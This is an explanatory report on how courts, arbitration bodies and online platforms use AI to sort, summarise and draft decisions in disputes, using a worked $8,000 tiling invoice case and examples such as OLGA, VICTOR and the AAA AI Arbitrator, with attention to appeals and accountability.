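# AI in dispute resolution and triage: audit, appeal and reversal of decisions

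## How disputes are decided and where AI enters

Courts, arbitration bodies and online marketplaces settle disputes about money, contracts, goods and services, and since the late 1990s they have used software for parts of that work. The early programs asked fixed questions and followed fixed rules. Newer ones use large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can summarize evidence, propose an outcome or write the decision itself. The subject of AI in dispute resolution includes all of these uses, as well as whether anyone can examine how a decision was made and whether a person who lost wrongly can get it reversed.

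In this report, triage means sorting incoming disputes by type, urgency or difficulty and sending each group through a different process. Adjudication means making a binding decision on a dispute after considering both sides.

### Five levels of automation

Software can be used in a case at five levels, which differ in how much of the decision already exists when a person looks at it.

1. Sort: the software assigns a dispute to a category, a queue or a procedure.
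2. Summarise: it condenses what the parties have submitted.
3. Recommend: it proposes an outcome, or a range of outcomes, and a person writes the decision.
4. Draft: it writes the decision, reasons included, and a person edits and signs it.
5. Decide: its output binds the parties unless somebody successfully challenges it.

At the first four levels, a person still makes the decision, at least formally. At the fifth, delegation, the person hands the decision over to the AI.

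Existing systems fall at different levels of this scale. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak run a level 3 pilot for certain crimes. The system analyses similar past cases and recommends a sentencing range to the judge, according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). China's "smart courts" use AI to search case law, process documents and predict decisions, according to *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025). That would put them at levels 2 and 3 at least. Estonia's justice ministry has stated that it is not developing a robot judge, although the country is often said to have one.

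Lawyers and court administrators mostly agree that risk rises with the level of AI involvement. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, places retrieving data from routine filings in its lowest risk category, along with spellcheck. In *(A)I rest my case*, Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed (2026) regard triage and summaries for a mediator as largely uncontroversial, but want much more scrutiny for outcome prediction, credibility scoring and automated decisions. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but it can mislead, because a summary that omits a crucial photograph can determine the outcome of a case just as a bad draft can.

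### An unpaid invoice in court

Suppose a builder in California retiles a bathroom and bills the homeowner $8,000, but she refuses to pay because the tiles are coming loose.

Before anyone considers the dispute over the tiles, someone has to work out which court should hear it. In small claims court, an individual can generally sue for up to $12,500 but a business for only $6,250, according to California Courts' official guide, *Small claims in California*. A sole proprietor counts as an individual, according to Mendocino County Superior Court's *Small Claims* page. So the builder can take his $8,000 claim to small claims court if he trades as a sole proprietor. If he has incorporated, the full claim has to go to the ordinary civil court, which is harder and more expensive to use. A program could sort the case correctly with two questions. In *The Order of Work*, Judge Scott Schlegel proposes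 automating more of this stage in courts generally, by running every filing through mechanical checks for compliance with procedural rules, page limits and deadlines.

The builder pays a filing fee of between $30 and $100 and typically gets a court date within one to two months. Neither side may bring a lawyer. He brings the contract, the invoice and some text messages, and she brings photographs and another tiler's estimate for the repair. Level 2 software could build a timeline and separate what they agree on (the price, the completion date) from what they dispute (why the tiles came loose). Such help is more useful to people without lawyers, who are also the least likely to notice what a summary has left out.

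The judge then decides. At level 3 the software might suggest awarding the $8,000 less the cost of the repair, at level 4 it would write that judgment, and at level 5 it would issue it without the judge.

If the builder wins, he still has to collect the money himself, because the court does not do it for him. Software can fill in the collection forms, but it cannot make the debtor willing or able to pay.

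Only the homeowner can appeal if she loses, because the builder started the case. According to California Courts' *Appeal (challenge) the judge's decision*, she has 30 days to appeal and the fee is $75. The appeal is a new trial, as the Los Angeles County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs' *Appealing the Decision* explains. This is fresh review, in which a court decides the case anew without deferring to the first decision. If she missed the court date, she must instead ask the court to cancel the judgment and set a new date. Software at this stage could check the deadline and direct her to the right form, which is sorting again, but with more at stake than at the start.

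### The same invoice in arbitration

Now suppose the building contract sends disputes to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private cases. In arbitration, a private decision-maker chosen by the parties, or under a contract they signed, decides the dispute. The arbitrator's binding decision is called an award.

An $8,000 claim falls under the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) fast-track procedure for two-party construction disputes of up to $150,000. The builder files a demand, a copy of the clause and a fee. The homeowner has seven days to answer, half the usual time, according to the construction lawyer Sean Farrell (2024). The *AAA Expedited/Fast Track Roadmap* sets out the rest. The parties receive a list of five candidates for arbitrator, and if they cannot agree on one, each may strike two names and rank the others. In 2024 the arbitrator's flat fee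 was $1,750, more than a fifth of the builder's invoice. For claims of this size the arbitrator decides on documents alone by default, though either party can ask for a hearing. The arbitrator issues the award within 14 days after the record closes and need not give reasons.

A documents-only case suits software unusually well because there is no witness to watch and everything the arbitrator will consider is in the file. The American Arbitration Association already offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party, documents-only construction cases, according to its *Construction Dispute Resolution* page. This invoice dispute meets that description.

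Courts enforce arbitration awards. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the first chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024), the winner has a year to ask a court to confirm the award. The court must do so unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies, and a confirmed award has the same force as a court judgment.

Those exceptions cover matters such as fraud, bias and arbitrators exceeding their powers, but not an arbitrator simply being wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates LLC v. Mattel Inc* (2008) that parties cannot widen the Act's grounds for review by contract. The Court reasoned that limited review preserves arbitration's "essential virtue of resolving disputes straightaway". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine titled its commentary on the ruling *Quick is better than right* (2008). The AAA's revised construction rules also prevent the loser from reopening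 the case with the arbitrator, who may clarify an award but not reconsider its merits, according to Cozen O'Connor's *AAA Updates Its Construction Industry Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures*.

If the arbitrator awards $80,000 because of an obvious arithmetic error, a court can correct the figure, but if the arbitrator misreads the homeowner's photographs and concludes that the tiles are sound, she still has to pay. In small claims court, she could have challenged the same mistake by paying $75 and spending another day at the courthouse.

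This design makes sense as a way to limit costs, since a full appeal over $8,000 could easily cost more than $8,000. But without appeals on the merits, the system relies heavily on the first decision. A human arbitrator who misreads a photograph makes that mistake in one case, while a program with a flaw may repeat the same mistake in every file with the same feature. Where awards carry no reasons and no court looks at the merits, it could take a long time for anyone to notice.

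### Online dispute resolution before language models

Little of this began with language models. In March 1999 eBay put a link on its site to an experimental mediation service that Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had set up. About 200 disputes arrived in two weeks. One person handled them all by email, and Katsh recalls in the Civil Justice Council's *The Evolution of ODR* that his team stopped the experiment a little early because it was overwhelming. (ODR stands for online dispute resolution.)

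eBay brought the work in-house in 2003 and hired Colin Rule to run it. By his account the site came to handle more than 60 million disputes a year, over purchases that averaged about $100, and even a staff of 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, describes the solution as a staircase. Software first helped the complainant identify the problem and the likely remedies. The buyer and seller then negotiated through the site, and if that failed, eBay and its payment company PayPal decided. Either party could move the case up a step. The designers did not give buyers an open text box for their first message, because angry openings tended to ruin the negotiation. Buyers picked from a form instead, and the software composed the complaint for them.

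*eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) explains that many disputes ended in negotiation, and that a customer support team ruled on the claim when a buyer and seller could not agree whether an item matched its description. The 60 million figure is therefore not a count of cases judged by a machine, though people often cite it as one.

The process for unpaid items did run at level 5. A seller reported that a winning bidder had not paid, and the bidder had seven days to respond. A seller who was still dissatisfied could give the bidder a "strike", and too many strikes in too short a time led to automatic suspension. Bidders could appeal, but they did not know that the software granted every first appeal automatically and that a person reviewed only later ones. Since 98 percent of appeals concerned a first strike, people had little to review.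 Rule puts the workload at a few thousand appeals a year, while the earlier article, which he co-wrote, gives tens of thousands of human interventions. Both figures are very small compared with the millions of cases that passed through the process.

This is the oldest large example of software deciding first with a person available on appeal, and the conditions were very favourable. The seller could recover only a listing fee, usually 1 or 2 percent of the price, and eBay could cancel a strike without loss to anyone. Because some pardons were automatic, the appeal figures are almost no evidence of how often the strikes were correct.

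British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body, took a more cautious route. The province legislated for it in 2012, and it opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* page, it started with disputes over strata property (condominiums) and added small claims of up to $5,000 in June 2017. People can begin with the Solution Explorer, a free, anonymous questionnaire that, according to CBABC's *What is the Solution Explorer*, runs on an expert system.

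Darin Thompson's *Creating New Pathways to Justice Using Simple Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes three parts of an expert system of this sort: a store of knowledge supplied by specialists, a set of if-then rules that selects from it, and a plain questionnaire that gathers the user's answers. Thompson was a lawyer at the province's justice ministry and drew on his observation of a tribunal project there. He imagines a student who has defaulted on a payday loan and is getting threatening letters. She finds dozens of guides to court procedure, but most are useless to her because nobody has sued her yet. The system uses her answers to identify what kind of problem she has, then offers something she can do herself, such as sending a template letter. If that fails, it directs her to the right process.

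The Legal Education Foundation reports more than 23,700 uses of the Solution Explorer between the summer of 2016 and the end of 2017. The tool works at level 1. The tribunal's human members, most of them part-time, decide the cases that do not settle. Because people wrote each of the tool's rules, a developer can trace any error to a particular line and fix it. Developers cannot correct a language model as directly.

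### What accountability means for an adjudicator

The standard account of accountability in political science comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this to AI as a sequence. Someone delegates a task to the system. A forum then asks for an explanation, gets a response, discusses it, reaches a judgement and imposes a sanction, after which the developers change the system. Kun argues that there is no accountability if the forum can only ask questions and cannot impose a sanction. The company or public body responsible for the software can answer to the forum and take the penalty in its place.

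An adjudicator is accountable when someone can obtain an explanation of the decision, question it, and impose consequences or change the result. The power to change the result is an addition for adjudication, because punishing a bad judge does not help a homeowner who has already paid $8,000 she did not owe.

By that standard, many human decisions do badly. The fast-track arbitrator may give no reasons, and no court will reconsider the merits. eBay's bidders could get a strike removed without anyone explaining it. The fair comparison for an AI system is with the procedure it would replace, which may be much worse than a reasoned judgment with a right of appeal.

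### Four positions

How far automation should go is a matter of dispute, and the main answers come down to four.

- AI sorts: software should direct disputes to the right place, and people should do the work that determines who wins.
- AI drafts and a human signs: software may write the decision, provided that a person checks it and takes responsibility for it.
- AI decides first, with a human on appeal: software may issue binding decisions in suitable cases, provided that the loser can have a person decide the matter afresh.
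- Only a human may decide: the authority to bind people belongs to people, however accurate the software becomes.

The last of these still allows courts to use computers. Schlegel wants automated checks on every filing, but he also holds that weighing credibility, interpreting the law and exercising discretion are irreducibly human, according to Thomson Reuters' account of his framework for judges. Someone who would limit AI to sorting because today's systems make too many mistakes might run the same courtroom as he does, and would disagree with him only once those mistakes became rare.

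## The case for letting AI sort disputes

The argument for AI triage starts with courts having too little time for their cases. *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (Barroso and Mello, 2025) reports that Brazil's courts received about 39 million new cases in 2024 and ended the year with more than 80 million pending. Brazilian judges closed 13 percent more cases than they received, but even at that pace the backlog would take about 16 years to clear. The average case already lasts four years.

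Colombia's Constitutional Court has a similar problem. Colombians can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right through a claim called a tutela, and the Court chooses which of these cases to review. It received about 160 a day in the early years of the 1991 constitution, 2,400 a day in 2019 and 5,000 a day in 2026, according to Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026). At ten minutes per case, one day's cases would take more than 100 people a full working day. Most of the cases concern health, and the Court would not catch up until 2028, according to Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026).

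Delay can also destroy a claim. In Stuttgart, thousands of car owners sued manufacturers over software that allegedly cut diesel emissions only during official tests. Since a 2023 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, an owner can recover 5 to 15 percent of the purchase price. But the court also adds the value the owner has got from driving the car to what the car is still worth, and if the total exceeds the price paid, no loss remains. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) implies that an owner can therefore have a good claim when filing but none by the time a judge reaches it.

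The existing queue isn't neutral either, because taking cases in order of arrival treats a family facing eviction next week the same as a company chasing an old invoice, and people who cannot wait settle for less or give up. Clerks can sort cases by hand, but this is slow. The Stuttgart appeals could run past 180 pages, consisted mostly of law firms' standard wording, and had the few relevant facts in a different place each time.

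Using AI to sort cases is attractive to cautious people because a judge still makes the decision. Brazil's Supreme Court put its sorting tools into service but did not release another tool it had built, which could propose draft decisions. Barroso, as the court's president, chose to hold it back because he thought the idea was not mature enough, though he and Mello expect such drafting to be inevitable one day.

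### How a dispute gets its path

A sorter works in roughly six steps. The $8,000 dispute over loose bathroom tiles can serve as the test case.

1. Reading: the software converts the filing into searchable text, including scanned pages, and separates the claim, the reply and the attachments.
2. Extraction: it pulls out the facts the court has asked for, such as the parties, the $8,000, the completion date and whether the homeowner disputes the price or the work.
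3. Classification: it assigns the dispute to a type, here an unpaid invoice with a complaint about quality.
4. Scoring: it estimates how likely the dispute is to need each path.
5. Routing: the court's rules turn the scores into a path. Parties who agree on most things go to settlement talks, and disputes that turn on paperwork go to a decision on documents. A full hearing is for cases where the judge has to question people, and an urgent track is for cases where waiting would do harm.
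6. Referral: if the scores are close or the extracted facts contradict each other, a person chooses the path.

The score helps only if it is calibrated. Among 100 disputes that each score 0.7 for needing a hearing, about 70 should turn out to need one. If only 30 do, the court is basing its rules on a score that overstates the need for hearings.

Calibration doesn't help much when the mistake happens earlier. Suppose the homeowner has no lawyer and writes that the tiles "keep popping up", without calling the work defective or asking for a reduction. If the software misses the complaint at step 2, it will classify the case as an undisputed debt and may give that classification a high confidence score. If it does, the case never reaches the person at step 6, who sees only the files the software flagged as doubtful.

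### An invented example with 10,000 disputes

Suppose a court receives 10,000 disputes a year (all the numbers here are invented). Of these, 1,000 need a hearing, because a judge who heard the parties might well decide differently from one who only read the file. A decision on documents takes half an hour of work and a hearing takes five hours, so hearing every dispute would take 50,000 hours.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 disputes need a hearing, and the AI sorter finds 95 percent of those but wrongly sends 10 percent of the rest to one. It would send 1,850 disputes to hearings, 950 of them necessary and 900 unnecessary. The remaining 8,150 would go through a shorter process without a hearing.

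1,850 × 5 + 8,150 × 0.5 = 9,250 + 4,075 = 13,325 hours

The work falls by 73 percent, and 50 people who needed a hearing don't get one.

Most of this saving comes from having a short path, which does not require AI. A clerk who sorted the files equally well, at 15 minutes each, would add 2,500 hours, for a total of 15,825. The software itself therefore accounts for 2,500 of the 36,675 hours saved, or about 7 percent. Its share would be larger with long files, since a clerk who needed an hour for each would add 10,000 hours. A court that already decides most of its small cases on documents can expect to save far less than 73 percent.

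The court can also choose how cautious to be. It sets a threshold, which is the score above which a dispute gets a hearing. Lowering the threshold produces more hearings and fewer wrongful denials:

| Needed hearings found | Other disputes sent to a hearing | Total hearings | Wrongly denied a hearing | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 1,070 | 200 | 9,815 |
| 90% | 6% | 1,440 | 100 | 11,480 |
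| 95% | 10% | 1,850 | 50 | 13,325 |
| 99% | 30% | 3,690 | 10 | 21,605 |
| 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Each further improvement takes more extra hours per wrongful denial prevented. Going from 80 to 90 percent takes about 17 hours for each one, going from 90 to 95 percent takes 37, and going from 95 to 99 percent takes 207. The court could prevent the last ten wrongful denials by hearing everyone, which would take about 2,840 hours for each.

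Someone has to decide how many hours a court should spend to prevent one wrongful denial of a hearing, because the data cannot determine that. Among these settings, a court willing to spend 100 hours should choose the 95 percent threshold, and one willing to spend 300 should choose 99 percent. If a court leaves the threshold to its software supplier, the supplier decides how many people may lose a hearing they needed.

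Referring doubtful files to a person can take much less time than lowering the threshold. Suppose a clerk spends half an hour on each of the 1,000 short-path files that came closest to getting a hearing, and finds 30 of the 50 mistakes among them. The reading takes 500 hours and the 30 extra hearings add 135, or about 21 hours per mistake corrected. This depends on the mistakes lying near the threshold, and the file of the homeowner whose complaint the software missed altogether would be far from it.

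### Courts that sort with AI

Stuttgart's Higher Regional Court had more than 13,000 diesel appeals pending in 2023, and hundreds more arrived every month. In 2022, it had launched an assistant called OLGA with IBM. For each appeal, OLGA searches the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply for facts the judges have specified, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. The judges also define the categories for sorting appeals. They can see where in the file each fact came from, and if OLGA finds contradictory answers, a judge decides how to handle the case.

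The judges can then group similar appeals and schedule those with the same lawyers for the same day. They can also reject manifestly unfounded appeals without an oral hearing, as German law allows. OLGA fills in the facts in the judges' template for such decisions.

After the 2023 ruling on damages, the project team set out to connect OLGA to a commercial database of used car values to identify owners with no remaining loss. For example, if an owner paid €30,000, has had €16,000 worth of driving and still has a car worth €15,000, the total of €31,000 exceeds the price, so the appeal becomes a candidate for the short path. In 2024 the court's specialised panels tried the procedure on at most 100 appeals each, first asking the parties for missing data. They later extended it to all pending appeals.

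Spoenle reports that fewer than 5,000 of the more than 28,000 appeals filed were left in the autumn of 2025, and partly credits OLGA. The 28,000 is a running total, so the fairer comparison is with the 13,000 pending in 2023. OLGA probably helped, but the judges also had a settled rule to apply after the 2023 ruling, and the pressure of diesel cases on the lower courts eased in 2025. Without a similar court that did not use OLGA, nobody can say how much it helped. The size of the backlog also does not show how many appeals were sorted wrongly.

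OLGA is in live use in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, according to *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026*, in which the heads of Germany's higher regional courts survey projects (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). Other German projects for mass claims are less advanced than their publicity might suggest. FraUKe, built for air passenger claims in Frankfurt, ended as a demonstrator. MAKI, which structures and compares the contents of files, was still in testing at the regional courts in Hildesheim and Osnabrück in April 2026.

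Brazil's Supreme Court has used VICTOR since 2018. The court hears certain constitutional appeals only if they raise a question that matters beyond the parties, a requirement Brazilian law calls general repercussion. VICTOR classifies incoming appeals by the question they raise. If the court has already settled that question in a binding precedent, it can refuse the appeal and return the case to the court it came from. A directory entry by IRCAI, an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices, describes VICTOR's output as suggestions that judges validate. A second system, VictorIA, has grouped similar cases since 2023, so the court can decide one and send the rest back for the lower courts to apply the result.

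These tools address a source of waste, since thousands of appeals may raise a question the court has already answered. It is harder to establish how often VICTOR picks the wrong question. In a master's dissertation on the system, Coelho suggests that the court publish detailed reports on how VICTOR works.

PretorIA helps Colombia's Constitutional Court select tutelas for review. It grew out of tests of Prometea, software from the University of Buenos Aires. Derechos Digitales' *AI and Inclusion* treats the two as separate systems and traces PretorIA's development from a proof of concept in late 2018 to a third phase at the end of 2020. Universidad del Rosario cites an Inter-American Development Bank study in which Prometea cut one procurement task from 90 minutes to one, and reduced the time for requests to send a case to trial from 167 days to 38. These results are not evidence about tutelas,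 because they come from a different system doing other kinds of work in Argentina.

Erick Rincón, the dean of law at Rosario, says that PretorIA selects cases by the judges' criteria and supports only an administrative step. It is unclear how much of the Court's daily intake now passes through it. The Court's backlog has persisted, but intake has doubled since 2019, so the backlog doesn't show that PretorIA is useless.

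### When sorting amounts to deciding

Opponents of AI triage dispute Rincón's description of it as "an administrative step". If the sorter sends a dispute down a path where nobody considers the point that would have won it, the person loses because of the path. A judge may sign the result, but by then the sorter has removed the judge's only chance to learn otherwise.

Courts that accept AI as an assistant still face this problem. India's Supreme Court published draft rules in June 2026 under which AI must stay "strictly subservient to human judgment". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* observes that the draft requires an answer to a question that the guidelines for arbitrators have addressed only in general terms: "where exactly does assistance end and adjudication begin?"

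The answer depends on what happens on the short path. In the tile dispute, the sorter influences the outcome but doesn't determine it, because an arbitrator or judge deciding on documents still reads both sides and can find for either. The homeowner loses the chance to explain her photographs in person, which may matter a great deal, but the person deciding the case still looks at them.

In the diesel cases, sorting comes closer to deciding, because the calculation that sends an owner down the short path also defeats the claim. If OLGA takes the wrong mileage from the file, the error affects both the routing and the draft rejection. The safeguards are the judge's check of the figures and the owner's chance to correct them beforehand.

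The objection is strongest where a court uses sorting to choose which cases it will take. A tutela claimant in Colombia has already had a ruling from a lower judge, but if the court doesn't select the case, it won't correct any error in that ruling. In Brazil, an appeal that only resembles an earlier case may be returned before any justice considers the difference. Spain's Constitutional Court admits no more than 1 percent of the individual rights appeals it receives, so it is hard to call screening a preliminary to the real decision. In July 2026, the court rejected the use of AI in screening these appeals (Pascual, 2026, *El Constitucional rechaza el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*).

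The objection is also serious because sorting mistakes are unlikely to affect everyone equally. A lawyer's filing states the claim in words the software has processed thousands of times. A person without a lawyer may bury the claim on the third page or describe it in terms no court uses. In the invented example, a disproportionate number of the 50 people wrongly denied a hearing could easily be those who most needed somebody to ask them a question.

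### Re-routing and random checks

Supporters of triage answer with two safeguards. One is a right to be re-routed. The court tells each person which path the case is on and why, and anyone who objects can move to a fuller one. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (Arnone and Giacalone, 2026) proposes a similar right for disputes over digital currencies. Users could challenge an automated output, ask for reconsideration, or move to a human when the case is complex or sensitive. The design is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it on real disputes.

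A right to object can correct most sorting errors in fewer hours than lowering the threshold would. Suppose 400 of the 8,150 people on the short path ask for a hearing, all of them get one, and they include 40 of the 50 people the sorter misplaced. The extra hearings take 1,800 hours, bringing the total to 15,125, and ten people still don't get a hearing they needed. Lowering the threshold achieves the same result but takes 21,605 hours. A right to object makes use of what people know about their own disputes that isn't in the filing.

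It works only if the right people ask. A homeowner who did not know how to present her complaint may not know that she should object to the path either. The request therefore has to be free and simple, and it should not need legal reasons. She also has to know that software sorted her case. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which sets policy for the country's judiciary, adopted rules in 2025 that make it possible to question and review AI results. But the same rules leave judges free to omit from a decision that they used AI, according to Barroso and Mello. Someone who never learns of the sorting will have trouble contesting it. (The Supreme Court is outside the Council's control, though it follows similar standards.)

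Random checks are meant to protect people who don't ask for a review. The court picks files at random from the short path, has someone examine them in full without seeing the sorter's score, and records how often the short path was the wrong choice. Without these checks, the court notices unnecessary hearings, because a judge has to sit through them, but misses cases that needed a hearing and didn't get one. Managers who respond to the complaints they receive will then tend to raise the threshold for a hearing, and the court's hours will look better every year.

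However, checks do little for most of the people whose files are sorted wrongly. In the example, 50 of the 8,150 short-path files are mistakes, so a check of 500 would find about three on average. Those three cases can then get hearings, but the other 47 depend on what the court does next. If all three files are handwritten, the court can recheck every handwritten file. If it only corrects the three and reports an error rate below 1 percent, the other 47 cases still won't get hearings.

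For a court choosing between a decision on documents and a hearing, the two safeguards are a good answer to the objection, provided that a person reads both sides' submissions in the cases decided on documents. They work much less well for a court that selects which cases to hear. Almost everyone refused by such a court would ask to be re-routed, and granting the requests would restore the original queue. Colombia could not offer a full review to each of 5,000 people a day, with or without PretorIA. The Court could still run random checks, and if they uncovered a pattern of wrongly rejected health claims, it could change its criteria and reopen the affected cases.

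## AI drafts the decision and a human signs it

Sorting cases can spare a court many hearings, but a person still has to read each remaining case, decide it and write the decision. Supporters of AI drafting want software to do most of this work too. The software would propose an outcome with reasons, and a judge or arbitrator would correct the text and sign it.

The main working example is the AI Arbitrator, which the AAA opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents. No major arbitration body had used such a tool before, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025). Despite the name, a human arbitrator issues every award, so the tool works at level 4 of the scale. The AAA says the software does not decide cases, but under its rules the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary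 decision" that a human then reviews and finalises.

The AAA built the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). Construction specialists then labelled examples and commented on the results. Software trained on past awards learns how arbitrators have decided, even when they were wrong. Courts almost never review awards on the merits, so nobody has marked the mistaken ones. In Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, construction lawyers ask which cases the AAA chose and who won them. Arbitrators in small fast-track cases need not give reasons, so a collection picked for its reasoning may also lean towards bigger disputes than the ones people will bring to the tool.

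### From filing to award

Suppose the builder and the homeowner with the loose tiles use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) set out most of the procedure. The builder files online and pays $2,500 for the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The homeowner has ten business days to agree. If she refuses, the builder gets a refund, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract requires it.

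This opt-in protects people from having the procedure forced on them. It also makes it harder for the loser to argue later that the arbitrator had no authority to use AI. But the parties can agree in advance, so a builder could put the AI-led rules in his standard contract, and a homeowner who signed it would have opted in before any dispute arose.

The builder then has ten business days to file his evidence and arguments, the homeowner has ten to answer, and he has ten to reply. The software summarises each side's material, and each side checks the summary, which guards against omissions. When the homeowner wrote only that the tiles "keep popping up", sorting software could mistake the invoice for an undisputed debt. Here she would see a summary of her position with no complaint about the work, and she could put the complaint back. Nobody is better placed to catch that mistake, but she has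 to notice that something is missing, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. If she files nothing, the case goes ahead with only the builder checking.

In the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator process, both parties can also comment on a summary of the whole case, which includes a timeline and the key issues. They then see nothing more until the final award. According to the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the software summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit and analyses each one for the arbitrator to comment on before it drafts the award.

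When editing the issues, the arbitrator can catch a wrong question, such as whether the homeowner complained within 30 days when the contract set no deadline. When commenting on the analysis, they can catch misapplied law or misread evidence. The draft cites the record, so the arbitrator can open the photograph behind a finding. They can also approve, edit or rewrite any part of the text.

The homeowner cannot help catch errors at this stage. If the analysis wrongly treats her photographs as showing normal wear, she finds out only when the award arrives, although she had the strongest motive to spot the mistake. The AAA could show both sides the draft, which would add another round of argument. That might not be worthwhile for an $8,000 dispute but probably would be for larger commercial claims.

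The software also picks the arbitrator who will check its work from the AAA's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and if a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the software appoints another. This guards against bias, but under the fast-track rules the parties could have struck names from a list and ranked the rest. Letting the software choose is harmless if the selection depends on conflicts and availability, but it would be a serious flaw if the selection ever took account of how much an arbitrator tends to rewrite its drafts.

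After the arbitrator signs, the parties have ten business days to ask for correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot reconsider the claims themselves, so any error of judgement has to be found before signing.

### The claimed savings

The AAA estimates savings of 20 to 25 percent in time and 35 to 45 percent in cost. It has also projected that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. These are the provider's own estimates, and the two for time are hard to reconcile, because the projected drop in days is a saving of roughly 40 to 50 percent.

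| Usual length | Length after a 20–25% cut | AAA's projected length | Cut implied by the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 45–48 days | 30–45 days | 25–50% |
| 75 days | 56–60 days | 30–45 days | 40–60% |

The claims agree only if a case that would have taken 60 days takes 45. The projection implies a 44 percent cut between the midpoints of the two ranges, about twice the percentage the AAA advertises.

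The projection also looks optimistic given the timetable in the rules. The response and the three rounds of submissions can take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The parties then comment on the case summary, and the award is due within five business days of those comments. If everyone uses the time allowed, the case lasts more than nine weeks. Either side can also ask for an extra five business days in each round. A case can finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties file early, or if the AAA starts counting later than the day of filing.

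Faster drafting can shorten a case only slightly, because the parties use most of the time. A fast-track arbitrator already has to issue the award within 14 days after the record closes. A deadline of five business days, usually one calendar week, is about seven days shorter, or roughly a tenth of a 60-to-75-day case. Shortening the case further would require other changes, such as quicker appointments or shorter submissions.

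The cost figure is harder to check because the AAA gives no baseline. If it refers only to fees, a $2,500 price that is 35 to 45 percent lower implies a usual cost of about $3,850 to $4,550. If it includes lawyers' bills, the usual cost can't be worked out from the price. For the builder, $2,500 is nearly a third of his claim. If the homeowner counterclaims for the cost of repairs, she pays another $2,500, and together they will have spent $5,000 to resolve a dispute over $8,000. Flat pricing suits a $60,000 claim much better, since $2,500 is only about 4 percent of it.

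The percentages also predate the launch, so they do not come from a record of finished cases. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave them in October 2025 and attributed them to "early testing". The product page now attributes similar figures to "early results from the AI Arbitrator". The law firm Gowling WLG reported wider ranges for the AAA's estimates, 20 to 35 percent for time and 30 to 50 percent for cost.

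### A tool in search of cases

*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the AI Arbitrator had not produced its first award by March 2026 and attributes this partly to the need for both sides to agree. This is plausible, because the party that owes money seldom gains from a faster decision once a dispute has started. Parties agree more readily before a dispute, but few if any contracts could have named the tool before late 2025, and construction disputes take time to arise.

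It is unclear whether anyone has received an award since then. In early December 2026 the product page listed 17 arbitrators and several industry prizes but no completed case. Arbitration is confidential, so an award could exist without outsiders knowing, though the AAA would have good reason to announce the first one.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has nevertheless extended its AI arbitrator to two-party commercial disputes decided on documents. It had planned to expand from the start. Its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), described construction as a narrow first use for testing the system's accuracy and oversight. Without published results from construction cases, a company considering the commercial version has to rely on the AAA's internal testing.

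Parties can try the technology in two ways without being bound by the result. Under the AI-led rules, both sides can agree that the award will be only advisory, in which case neither can use it as evidence elsewhere. The other option is the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March. It needs only one party, which uploads its documents and receives a simulated decision with the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. No arbitrator issues an award. The AAA suggests using the simulator to prepare a legal or negotiating strategy, or to settle expectations between lawyers and their clients.

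The simulator can show the builder that his contract does not support part of his invoice, which is worth knowing before he pays $2,500. But he can upload only his own documents, so the prediction leaves out the evidence of bad work, which is the homeowner's photographs and the second tiler's estimate. He may end up less willing to settle as a result.

The simulator also lets a party rehearse. The law firm Dechert advises clients to organise submissions for "AI readability", with clear headings and concise statements, and suggests trial runs in the simulator. Much of this is good advice for human readers too. But a company with many disputes could test differently worded versions of the same case and keep the one that does best. Because the two tools share their reasoning, that version might also do better in the real case. A homeowner in her only arbitration is unlikely to run such tests.

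### Why supporters rely on the signature

The argument for AI drafting is that the drafts can be imperfect as long as someone answers for them. Andrew Barton, who oversees the tool at the American Arbitration Association (AAA), told Akin Gump that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". On this view, the arbitrator must find and correct the software's mistakes and is responsible for any that remain. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the association adds that AI lacks the professional responsibility of a human arbitrator.

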